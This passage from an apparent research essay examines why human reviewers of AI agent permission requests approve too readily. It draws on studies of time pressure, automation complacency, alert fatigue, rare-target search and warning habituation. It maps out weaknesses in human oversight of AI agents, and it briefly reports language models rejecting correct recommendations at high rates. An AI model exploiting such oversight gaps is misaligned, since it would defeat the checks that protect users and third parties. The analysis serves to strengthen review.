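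Even at 25 seconds, people saved time mostly by opening fewer boxes. They cut the number they opened by 38% and the time per box by only 14%, so "the same thing faster" describes their behavior only loosely. The grid had 20 boxes, so their 23 openings were enough to see everything once, and they may mainly have stopped looking at things twice. At 15 seconds they opened about 17, so on average they left some of the information unread.

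The evidence for the last stage is also weaker than the sequence suggests. On the search-pattern index, which runs from +1 to −1, the 15-second limit shifted people's scores by only 0.06, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People also divided their time less evenly among the attributes, and that effect was statistically significant. The order of the stages is inferred from comparing two small groups with different deadlines, not from watching one person go through them as time ran down.

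When one outcome was far more likely than the rest, the index moved by 0.25 towards searching by attribute, roughly four times the effect of the deadline. Böckenholt and Hynan found that this index is biased when the grid changes shape, but the grid had the same shape throughout, so that bias can't explain the difference. The shift is probably the best evidence that people respond to accuracy as well as effort, because unequal probabilities make it safer to look only at the most likely outcome without making any strategy easier to carry out.

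People also needed practice to adapt to the deadline. In the first half of the 15-second experiment, their relative accuracy was 0.33 with the deadline and 0.63 without it. In the second half, it was 0.63 with the deadline and 0.61 without it. This early drop in accuracy matters because a reviewer's early decisions can be as consequential as later ones.

### Learning which strategy pays

A theory in which people choose the best strategy for a problem has to say how they know which one it is. If they worked out the cost and accuracy of every strategy first, that would take more effort than simply weighing the options. Lieder and Griffiths, in *When to use which heuristic*, propose that people gradually learn it from experience. For each strategy, a person learns to predict the reward and the time it will take from features of the problem. They then use the strategy with the highest value of

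expected reward − (cost of a second × expected seconds)

and adjust their predictions according to what happens.

Suppose, with invented figures, that full weighing earns an average of 100 cents and takes 60 seconds, a shortcut earns 80 cents in 10 seconds, and picking without looking earns 50 cents in no time. If a second is worth 0.2 cents, then after subtracting the value of the time, full weighing yields 88 cents, the shortcut 78 and not looking 50. If a second is worth 1 cent, they yield 40, 70 and 50. The shortcut is best when a second is worth between 0.4 and 3 cents, and above 3 cents not looking is best. On this view, rubber-stamping doesn't need a separate explanation, since it is what people do when even a quick look seems to take more time than it is worth.

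There is some evidence that people learn this way. Children choose better strategies for mental arithmetic as they gain experience. In an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto (2006), adults repeatedly chose between investments. Within minutes, they adapted to whether one attribute was enough to identify the better investment.

But what people learn depends on the feedback they get. Payne and colleagues' students found out immediately when they were too slow, because time ran out. They didn't see how each gamble turned out, because the researchers played only one of their 40 choices, at the end. They could therefore learn to finish in time without learning much about whether they had chosen well. A reviewer who approves something harmful and never hears about it is in much the same position. The reviewer sees the time saved by each quick approval but not the harm, and so may come to believe that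 a bad shortcut works.

### Is it a choice or just running out of time?

A hard deadline is a weak test of the theory. If somebody has 15 seconds and weighing the options takes a minute, they will do something simpler whether or not they have compared the effort and accuracy of each method. A better test lets people take as long as they like but penalizes them for being slow.

In the first of three studies in *Inferences under time pressure* (Rieskamp and Hoffrage, 2008), people searched a computerized information board before making a judgment. Time pressure again led them to rely more on noncompensatory strategies. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that people under pressure looked up less information and searched more by attribute. *When time is money* covers preferences instead of judgments. Its simulations showed that the lexicographic rule is very attractive when delay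 is costly, and in two experiments people generally adapted to the cost, though not always.

These results make it hard to attribute the whole effect to people running out of time. But they don't show that weighing information takes too much mental effort, because in each case people also had to uncover the information piece by piece.

### When weighing is fast

In *Multiple-reason decision making based on automatic processing*, Glöckner and Betsch argue that Mouselab itself largely causes the switch. Opening boxes one at a time is slow, so a person in a hurry can't collect enough facts to weigh, even if weighing them would be easy. In three experiments, they compared choices in Mouselab with choices where all the information was visible. When people could see everything at once, they made choices that matched full weighing, and did so "extremely quickly". Glöckner and Betsch attribute this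 to a partly automatic process in which facts and options activate one another in parallel, rather than through a series of multiplications and additions.

The step-counting experiments give some support to this. According to Bettman and colleagues, the mouse movement in a single read takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and a glance takes 0.2 seconds or a little more. (Elsewhere in the same reports they say a move takes less than a tenth of a second, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.2 to 0.8 range.) In our example with four options and five attributes, the 40 reads take about 48 of the 106 seconds. At 0.2 seconds each, they would take 8 seconds.

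The estimated times for arithmetic also look too long. By those estimates, fully weighing a set of gambles like the ones Payne and colleagues used should take about 84 seconds, but people without a deadline took about 50. Either many of them didn't weigh everything, or they did so in a way that takes less work than multiplying and adding. We can't tell which from the timings.

*Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* (Bobadilla-Suarez and Love, 2017) questions the assumption that using less information saves time by comparing two shortcuts. With take-the-best, people check the facts in order of importance and choose as soon as one favors an option. With tallying, they count the facts that favor each option, regardless of importance. Take-the-best uses less information, but people were slower with it and did worse with it under time pressure. To use it, they had to find the most important fact and ignore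 the others. When a changed display made that fact easier to find, the result reversed.

This makes it hard to predict behavior from step counts alone. The count for the lexicographic rule includes finding the largest weight, but not the effort of ignoring everything else on the screen. A reviewer who wants to check only the destination of an upload may find this harder in a long block of text than one would expect from a count of facts.

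Even under very short deadlines, people sometimes use more than one fact. In *Satisficing in split-second decision making is characterized by strategic cue discounting* (Oh, Beck and colleagues, 2016), people classified things from several cues at different speeds. With enough time, they used all the cues and weighted them well. With less than a second, they dropped the least informative cues and still combined the rest. In Payne and colleagues' terms, they selected information but didn't switch strategies, although their deadline was far shorter than 15 seconds.

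### How predictable the switch is

The safest prediction in the laboratory is that people under pressure will use less information and favor what they think matters most. Payne and colleagues found this with gambles, Rieskamp and Hoffrage found it with judgments, and Oh and colleagues found it when people had to respond too quickly to deliberate.

It is much less certain that people will also stop weighing the facts. They seem most likely to stop when each fact takes work to uncover, there isn't time to uncover them all, and one fact matters far more than the others. A reviewer who has to open a script, a log and a settings file to judge an action faces at least the first of these conditions. If the same facts are in plain view, Glöckner and Betsch's results suggest the reviewer will probably keep weighing them.

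Predicting when a particular person will switch is even harder. When Bettman and colleagues let the time and effort assigned to each kind of step vary by participant, the step counts explained 90% of the variation in time, up from 84%, and 80% of the variation in felt effort, up from 59%. People evidently differ a good deal in which mental steps they find tiring. Two reviewers with the same queue and deadline could therefore start taking shortcuts at quite different points, and a prediction that is good on average might be wrong for both of them.

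## From choosing among options to approving one request

Nearly all of these experiments gave people several options and asked them to pick one. A reviewer gets proposals one at a time, can allow each with a keypress, and often has to find the relevant facts. A harmful action may hurt customers or colleagues who never saw the request. Some laboratory findings apply to this setting better than others, and a few of the best known don't apply when there is only one proposal to consider.

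### One proposal instead of several

Elimination by aspects and the lexicographic rule both work by comparing options, so neither can settle whether to allow a single command. Payne's finding that people start to screen when options multiply doesn't directly apply either, because a reviewer with a hundred requests in a queue doesn't have to pick one and can allow them all. The rules that carry over are those that test an option against a standard, such as the conjunctive rule and the short decision trees from medicine and the courts.

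People also search for information differently when they judge options than when they choose among them. In *The effects of response mode and importance on decision-making strategies*, Billings and Scherer (1988) gave 104 college students information boards that described eight candidates for residence hall adviser. Some students chose the best candidate, and others assessed how well each would perform. The researchers expected the students who judged to look up more information, search more evenly and read candidate by candidate. The type of response strongly affected every measure of search. They warn against generalizing from judgment to choice, and the same caution should apply to generalizing from choice to judgment.

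Approving a request resembles judging because the reviewer has no other options to compare it with. Reviewers may therefore be more thorough than the choice experiments suggest. But the students who judged had to rate how good each candidate was, while a reviewer only has to say yes or no. A reviewer can reject a request after finding one bad fact, or approve it without looking at any facts.

Courts are a closer match, because a judge rules on one case at a time. In the London bail hearings described earlier, the judges relied on police, prosecution and court decisions. Dhami's *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003) found that those decisions weren't significantly related to the characteristics of the case, so they were a poor substitute for looking at it.

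Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, used 639 closed cases from two traffic judges in an Israeli town to see whether a simple heuristic would again predict rulings better than weighing. Critics had pointed out that Dhami's heuristic had one more adjustable parameter than its rival, so Leiser and Schatzberg let each type of model use its best settings. The heuristic no longer came out ahead, but it fitted the rulings nearly as well as weighing did, with only a fraction of the variables. That leaves it open which method the judges used. (Both judges declined to discuss it.)

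The heuristic in these studies is still useful here because it was built for single cases. A person using it starts with a default decision and checks up to *k* facts in a fixed order. They switch to the other decision at the first fact that warrants it, and otherwise keep the default. For most reviewers the default is presumably "allow". A reviewer in a hurry checks fewer facts, so they have fewer chances to find a reason to deny. This makes them more lenient without lowering their standard for any single fact. If the default were "deny", checking fewer facts would make them stricter.

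### A ready-made "yes"

An agent that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it, whereas participants in the apartment and gamble experiments chose among options without a recommendation.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey recorded what people looked at before they approved a machine's proposal. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the student could confirm or veto. If the student confirmed it, the aid carried out the repair. To check the diagnosis, students had to click on each hidden reading they needed, which then appeared for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

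Before that point the students had checked carefully. In the two groups that worked longest with the aid, those who had never seen it fail opened 92% of the readings they needed, and those who had seen one early failure opened 97%. Even so, 11 of the 88 confirmed the wrong diagnosis. Six hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of those seem to have looked at the readings without really taking them in.

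So people still search when they could just say yes, at least under good conditions. These students had about four hours of training, passed a test, were warned to always cross-check, and dealt with roughly one fault every six minutes. But a complete search record doesn't guarantee that someone really reviewed the information. This is a more serious problem for approval than for choice, because a reviewer who stops thinking can simply confirm, while someone who stops thinking halfway through choosing an apartment still has to pick one.

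Nine of the 11 errors came from the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference, though with so few errors the study could have detected only a large effect.

Other experiments with the same kind of task had worse results. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that between 21% and 75% of participants in two earlier studies followed a wrong diagnosis, mostly without checking it properly. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. A developer who answers requests while writing something else also has tasks competing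 for their attention.

### Nine seconds each

The finding that people under pressure look at less information transfers best. If anything, the effect should be stronger for reviewers, because they have to search for the facts. Leiser and Schatzberg cite a review by Bröder and Newell, who argue that researchers may have overestimated the effort of weighing facts and that most of the effort lies in finding them. The fast, partly automatic weighing that Glöckner and Betsch describe needs the facts to be in view. Even then it is hard to predict, since little was known about when people rely on it, as Söllner, Bröder and Hilbig (2013) point out in *Deliberation versus automaticity in decision making*.

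Suppose the developer in our example needs 7 seconds to check each of the six facts. A full review then takes 42 seconds. The 7-second figure is invented, but the total is close to the 39-second median for the most detailed prompt in the experiment described earlier. At that rate, a hundred requests take 70 minutes. If the developer has 15 minutes, each request gets 9 seconds, which is enough to check one fact and press a key.

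That is tighter than the deadlines in the gamble experiments. Nine seconds is 21% of 42, while Payne and colleagues' 15-second limit left people about 30% of the time they normally took.

The developer doesn't have to split the time evenly, though. They could use the 15 minutes to check one fact on all 100 requests, or to check all six facts on 21 requests and allow the other 79 without looking at them. The laboratory experiments mostly set a time limit for each choice, so they offer little evidence about which approach people would take. But we can work out which would catch more harmful requests. The table gives the catch rate, the share of harmful requests the developer denies.

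| Where the harm shows | One fact on all 100 requests | Six facts on 21 requests |
|---|---|---|
| In one fact, equally often each of the six | 17% | 21% |
| In one fact, and half the time it is the one checked | 50% | 21% |
| Only in two facts taken together | 0% | 21% |

This assumes that harmful requests are spread randomly through the queue, that the developer recognizes the harm once they see the relevant facts, and that they allow whatever they haven't examined. The one-fact plan leaves 200 seconds unused, enough for 28 more checks, which would close the gap in the top row.

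When harm is spread evenly over the facts, how the developer distributes the checks hardly matters, because they can make only about 128 checks in 15 minutes and a full review needs 600. Checking a single fact works much better than the other strategies if that fact reveals much of the harm, just as the lexicographic rule did well in the simulations when the weights were very unequal. In the bottom row, checking a single fact catches none of the harm.

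### When someone else bears the loss

In the gamble experiments, people who chose badly risked only their own winnings. Checking a request always takes a reviewer's own time, but the reviewer often bears little of the harm the check would prevent.

According to the effort-accuracy account, this should make shortcuts more attractive. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, full weighing earned 20 cents more than a shortcut but took 50 seconds longer, so it was the better choice if time was worth less than 0.4 cents a second. If the reviewer feels only a tenth of the gains and losses, the advantage shrinks to 2 cents, and the shortcut is better if time is worth more than 0.04 cents a second.

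There is little direct evidence for this. Billings and Scherer told some of their students that policymakers would use the results to decide what information to gather on future applicants, and told others that the study was testing theories of decision-making. What the students were told affected how they searched far less than whether they were judging or choosing. However, the policy purpose made the task only mildly more important, and nobody stood to lose anything.

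Decision-makers can also become stricter when other people bear the losses. *The power of simplicity* describes doctors at a Michigan hospital who had to decide whether patients with chest pain should go to the coronary care unit. To protect themselves against lawsuits, they sent about 90% of them there, though only about 25% had a coronary problem that warranted it. The unit became overcrowded and the quality of care fell. The doctors had reason to fear blame for missing a heart attack, but not for admitting a patient unnecessarily. A developer whose manager notices late work immediately, and a data leak perhaps months later, has an incentive to be lenient instead. We therefore can't predict from the laboratory findings whether a reviewer will be strict or lenient unless we also know what the reviewer gets blamed for.

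### When one fact is enough

A veto on irreversible actions can be a better policy than weighing, even for a reviewer with plenty of time. To see when, let *c* be the cost of denying a harmless request, *L* the loss from allowing a harmful one, and *p* the chance that the request is harmful. The reviewer should deny it if

p > c ÷ (c + L)

Suppose the developer loses five minutes by denying a request, because the agent has to find another way or the developer has to run the command by hand, and a mistaken permanent deletion destroys 100 hours of work. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 6,005, or about 1 in 1,200. To justify allowing the deletion, the other five facts would have to make the developer more than 99.9% sure that it is harmless. They rarely can, so the developer might as well deny it after the first check and save 35 seconds. If restoring the files would take only half an hour, the threshold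 is 1 in 7. The other facts can easily move the chance of harm across that threshold, so they are worth checking.

The case for a veto therefore depends on denials doing little harm. In our example the disk is nearly full. If the machine is a live server that will crash without more space, and the crash would set work back by 50 hours, the threshold rises to 1 in 3 and the veto is a bad rule.

It also depends on the deciding fact being easy to check. A reviewer can see at a glance that a command deletes something, but may have to open the backup script to find out whether the deletion is irreversible, meaning that no usable copy exists. A reviewer who vetoes every deletion instead will deny many that someone could undo.

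A less drastic policy uses the one fact to decide which requests get a full review. Checking reversibility on all 100 requests takes 700 seconds, and checking the remaining facts takes another 35 seconds for each request that fails. If five fail, the developer finishes in 875 seconds, just within the 15 minutes. If 20 fail, the review takes over 23 minutes. Koele and Westenberg described this two-phase strategy for choices, and it also works quite well for single requests, provided that few fail the first check.

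### When harm lies in a combination

A one-fact rule fails when no single fact looks wrong. Suppose an agent asks to load records into a database:

| | Test database | Live database |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Harmless | Fake orders reach customers |
| Live records | Private data is exposed to testers | Harmless |

Half of the harmful cases and half of the harmless ones involve test records, and the rest involve live records, so a reviewer who knows only which records the agent wants to load can't tell whether the request is harmful. Knowing only the database doesn't help either. A veto based on either fact alone denies one harmful case and one harmless one.

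Scoring each fact and adding up the scores doesn't work here either. Suppose a reviewer scores test records and the test database 0, live records *a* and the live database *b*, and allows a request if its total is above some cutoff *T*. To allow test records into the test database, *T* must be below 0. To deny the two mismatches, *a* and *b* must each be no higher than *T*. Their sum is then at most 2*T*, which is below *T* because *T* is negative, so the reviewer would also deny loading live records into the live database. No choice of scores and cutoff gets all four cases right, so the reviewer has to check whether the two facts match.

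Simple decision trees have this weakness because of how they save effort. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning* notes that people can cut complexity enormously by treating facts as independent, and that participants in experiments seem to do so unless they have strong evidence against it. Someone who doesn't make that assumption faces over a million possible combinations of 20 yes/no facts. Six facts have only 64, but no one will go through 64 combinations in 42 seconds. A reviewer therefore needs to know in advance which pairs of facts matter, such as the kind of data and its destination.

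Even then, both parts of the pair have to be available. In Hossain and colleagues' example of the auditor's file, the relevant pair was the user's instruction and the agent's earlier copying step, and the final request showed neither.

### Patent examiners with half the time

US patent examiners have a default much like the reviewer's. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it has to grant it. Granting requires essentially no written justification.

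*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) makes use of how the Patent Office sets workloads. Each promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets per application by roughly 10 to 15%, and the allowance falls by about half between pay grades GS-7 and GS-14. For applications in artificial intelligence, it falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4. The researchers followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner with their own earlier record. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promotion shouldn't bring easier cases.

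The table shows the changes from GS-7 to GS-14, in percentage points.

| Measure | Average | Change | Change, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner supplied | 55% | −5.1 | −2.0 |
| US patents also granted in both Europe and Japan | 44% | not given | −7.0 |

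Examiners with less time searched somewhat less and granted considerably more, as the default rule predicts. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as GS-7 examiners, the overall grant rate would be about 14 percentage points lower.

The change in the grounds for rejection is especially relevant to approval requests. To reject an invention as not new, an examiner needs one earlier document that covers it. To reject it as obvious, they have to start from a document that covers part of it and either combine it with others or show that a skilled person would have filled the gap. Obviousness rejections fell the most after promotions, while the other kinds only leveled out, so the first check examiners cut back on was the one that requires combining facts.

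Examiners may also have become more lenient because nobody was checking, since the last two promotions let them sign off on some or all of their own decisions. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Within a grade, rates eventually tended to drift down, then jumped at the next promotion. Growing carelessness wouldn't produce that pattern, though it could arise if supervisors informally checked less after each promotion.

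The measures are also rough. The figures for cited work and foreign grants cover only applications that became US patents, and promotions change which applications do. The foreign results suggest the extra patents were weaker than average, but not that each was invalid. Nobody recorded what examiners read or how they spent their hours. An examiner with 23 hours has a very different job from a reviewer with 9 seconds, so the direction of the effect is more likely than its size to apply to the reviewer.

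### Doctors and their alerts

Clinicians who get warnings and reminders from a patient-record system work at a pace closer to that of reviewers. They see thousands of these messages a year, and the easiest response is to dismiss them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The data included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

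They measured workload, complexity and repetition separately, though people often lump the three together as overload. They measured workload by the number of patients and visits per year, and complexity by the number of alerts per visit and how many other conditions the patients had. Repetition was the share of alerts that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

Workload had no detectable effect on whether clinicians accepted reminders. Acceptance rates were 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, which would take a clinician from the median rate of 19.4% to about 13.6%. They were a further 10% lower for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of repeated reminders. Acceptance was also lower when patients were sicker, but this association narrowly missed statistical significance after adjusting for the other factors.

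The researchers count alerts per visit as complexity, but it measures how many messages a clinician has to answer in a given time, which is volume. Visits per year is a poor measure of volume, because a part-time doctor with half the annual visits can be just as rushed on the days they work. The result therefore suggests that requests spread over a year do little harm, while several arriving together do more.

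Repeated dismissals also have two possible explanations. When clinicians dismissed a reminder, they dismissed later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first one. They may have stopped reading the reminders or remembered that the patient had refused the vaccine. The study found no steady decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders, which counts against simple habituation, though six is a small number.

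The results for drug warnings were much weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall, and none of the expected declines was statistically significant after adjustment. Contrary to expectation, clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders.

The study compares clinicians' averages, so those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't measure whether a dismissal was a mistake, and many dismissals are right. We can't tell from it whether busy clinicians missed important alerts more often or just became quicker at ignoring useless ones.

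### Tired, but not rushed

Reviewers may get worse simply because they have been deciding all day. This idea is often called decision fatigue, and there is evidence for it. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles. In one, an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, financial analysts became less accurate and relied more on heuristics as they issued more forecasts in a day.

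Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, argue that most such studies left researchers too free to choose what counted as fatigue after seeing the data. They planned their own tests, and a journal accepted the plan, before they had access to the new data. The data covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently callers needed care.

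The main tests made two comparisons, each using a much smaller part of the data. One compared nurses taking calls at the same time of the afternoon, some after an average of 6.5 hours at work and others after about 40 minutes. The other compared calls before and after a break. If tired nurses fall back on shortcuts, they should more often give the rating they usually give for that type of complaint. The odds of doing so were 7% higher late in a shift and 9% lower before a break, but both differences were compatible with no effect. The urgency ratings themselves barely changed. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

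This is good evidence against the claim that several hours of difficult decisions reliably push professionals towards their defaults. It also casts doubt on studies that use time of day as a stand-in for fatigue. The Swedish nurses also gave more of the highest urgency ratings in the evening, but the mix of callers changes over the day.

The nurse finding is consistent with the patent study, because tired nurses had no less time for each case. Call lengths barely differed, though they were slightly shorter late in a shift and slightly longer before a break. The finding is also consistent with the one about several reminders in one visit, since nurses took one call at a time, typically for six to seven minutes. They also used software that guided them through the symptoms, which may have kept their questions much the same however tired they were. And they had to come up with a rating themselves,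 while a tired reviewer can accept the agent's proposal.

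## Why rare harmful requests slip through

A reviewer's catch rate can fall even if they never turn to a shortcut, so a falling rate doesn't show that people have stopped weighing the facts. Because harmful requests are so rare, someone who weighs all six facts every time may start to need a stronger reason to deny a request. They may also stop noticing a prompt they have seen hundreds of times, or come to trust an agent that has nearly always been right. Any of these changes can happen even when the reviewer is rested and has plenty of time.

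### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory describes a reviewer by two numbers, sensitivity and threshold. The reviewer forms an overall impression of how suspicious each request is, and harmful requests usually seem more suspicious than harmless ones. The standard version of the theory assumes that the impressions from each group follow a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide. Sensitivity, or *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations. The threshold is how suspicious a request has to seem before the reviewer denies it.

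The best threshold depends on how rare harm is and what each kind of mistake costs. A miss is approving a harmful request, and a false denial is denying a harmless one. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. The reviewer should deny a request if the impression it gives is more than

((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false denial ÷ cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. This is the earlier rule for vetoing deletions, rewritten to keep the base rate separate from what the reviewer learns by looking.

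Suppose *d′* is 2 and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The harmless curve is centered at 0 and the harmful curve at 2. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false denial, the formula gives 999 ÷ 1,000, or almost 1. The best threshold is then halfway between the centers, at 1, where a harmful request and a harmless one are equally likely to produce the same impression. With this threshold, the reviewer catches about 84% of harmful requests and wrongly denies about 16% of harmless ones.

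Suppose somebody else bears most of the harm, so a miss feels only ten times worse to the reviewer than a false denial. The formula then gives 99.9, and the threshold moves to 3.3, well past the center of the curve for harmful requests. The catch rate drops to about 10%, and the reviewer wrongly denies only about one harmless request in 2,000.

If a false denial does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 1,000, mistakes do an average of 317 units of harm per 1,000 requests with the first threshold and 904 with the second. But the reviewer feels a miss as only 10 units, so for them the averages are 160 and 9.5. A reviewer who misses nine in ten harmful requests may therefore be responding sensibly to how mistakes affect them personally.

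The catch rate also falls when harm becomes rarer and nothing else changes:

| Base rate | Catch rate if a miss costs 10 times a false denial | Catch rate if it costs 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 44% |

This can cancel out an improvement in the agent. In the right-hand column, a reviewer misses about 0.16 harmful requests per 1,000 reviewed, whether 1 in 100 requests is harmful or 1 in 1,000. The safer agent does reduce the share of harmless requests that the reviewer wrongly denies, from 56% to 16%.

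We can also calculate *d′* from a reviewer's decisions by converting the catch rate and the false-denial rate to positions on a standard bell curve (84% becomes +1 and 16% becomes −1) and subtracting the second from the first. Both of the thresholds above give a *d′* of 2. If the catch rate fell to 50% while false denials stayed at 16%, *d′* would be only 1. A shortcut that skips important facts should lower *d′* because the reviewer has less information. Raising the threshold makes the reviewer deny fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, but leaves *d′* unchanged.

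Anthropic's figure of 97% approvals would fit a catch rate of about 19% if *d′* were 1, 55% if it were 2, and 87% if it were 3. (This assumes that nearly all the requests were harmless and that users denied the ones that seemed most suspicious.)

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied language models that accepted or rejected another model's recommendations. They measured how many errors the models caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected. When a recommendation came with a longer account of the checks behind it, the models still caught over 99% of the errors but rejected more correct recommendations. In the most affected model, these wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%. Measuring only the errors caught would have missed this change. People may well respond differently to such accounts.

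### Searching for something that is rarely there

Much of the evidence that rarity affects people's thresholds comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers displays somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) recount in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed in 2005 that after many displays with no target, people give up sooner on each display, often before they would have found a target.

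Fleck and Mitroff asked ten people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects, and got much the same result. I have added *d′* to their figures, calculated from the group averages:

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

People missed three times as many tools when tools were rare, but they also raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity hardly changed.

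Some of this was probably hasty keypressing. Ten other people did the same task but could press a key to reverse their previous answer. After their corrections, they missed 4% of tools when half the displays had one and 10% at both of the lower rates, a difference that could be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent". A habitual keypress and a higher threshold have the same effect on the figures, so *d′* can't distinguish them. The equivalent for a reviewer is approving a command and realizing a second later what it does, and the realization helps only if someone can still stop the command.

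People in that experiment spent less than three seconds on each display on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity would cause such misses among radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening. With these added, about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 inserted cases in one sitting, they missed 12%.

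False alarms were lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These rates imply a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the later session, so a higher threshold may not be the whole explanation. The radiologists also knew that the later session was a study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), however, found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

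*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised people's thresholds by an average of 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. There was no clear difference between professionals and novices. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often happens when researchers or journals favor striking results. The analysis also included fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, mostly because the others lacked data.

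The shift was much larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the size of the effect is hard to predict for them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even become more willing to call something a target when targets are rare. But the feedback reviewers do get favors approval, because the time an approval saves is easier to see than the harm it causes. I therefore expect reviewers to become more lenient, though perhaps less so than people in the laboratory.

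Rarity can also change how much people look at. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that people have separate thresholds for how much evidence they need before calling an item a target and how long they search before giving up. In a review of baggage screening, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) report that people look directly at fewer objects in each display as targets get rarer. So when a reviewer opens fewer files, the search record alone won't show whether they have adopted a shortcut or are giving up sooner because they expect to find nothing.

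Mind wandering is another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether people had been thinking about the search. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for much of the effect of rarity, though they think rarity also has some direct effect. I'm cautious about this explanation because people searching for rare targets reported clearly more mind wandering only on displays that contained a target. They couldn't have known beforehand which displays those were, so the search itself may have influenced what they reported.

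Reviewers' chance of missing a harmful request may depend on how rare that kind of harm is, as well as how rare harm is overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who regularly catches bad deletions might miss the one upload in several thousand that goes to a public site.

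### Prompts that all look the same

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly without consequence. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain that the brain stores a model of a warning the first time it appears and compares later warnings with it. If they match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning itself. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in visual areas of the brain already dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

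On five consecutive workdays, Vance and colleagues showed security warnings to participants in a brain scanner while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Attention declined over the week, recovering only partly overnight. It fell much less when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

A weaker brain response doesn't necessarily lead to a worse decision, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their own devices. People heeded the apps' permission warnings much less often over time. The decline was slower among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and they still heeded most warnings at the end.

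Changing the warnings' appearance helped, which is hard to explain if people were just learning that the apps were safe, because a warning that jiggles or zooms in gives no new information about an app. The comparison is imperfect because the other two variations, a red background and a symbol such as an exclamation mark, may have made the warnings seem more serious as well as less familiar.

Harmful and harmless requests also usually appear in identical approval prompts. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether habituation to routine messages carries over to important ones. In the online study, 600 people sorted pictures of Batman, with ten seconds for each. Some saw a security message after the first picture, and others saw it only after clicking through 14 routine notices about their performance.

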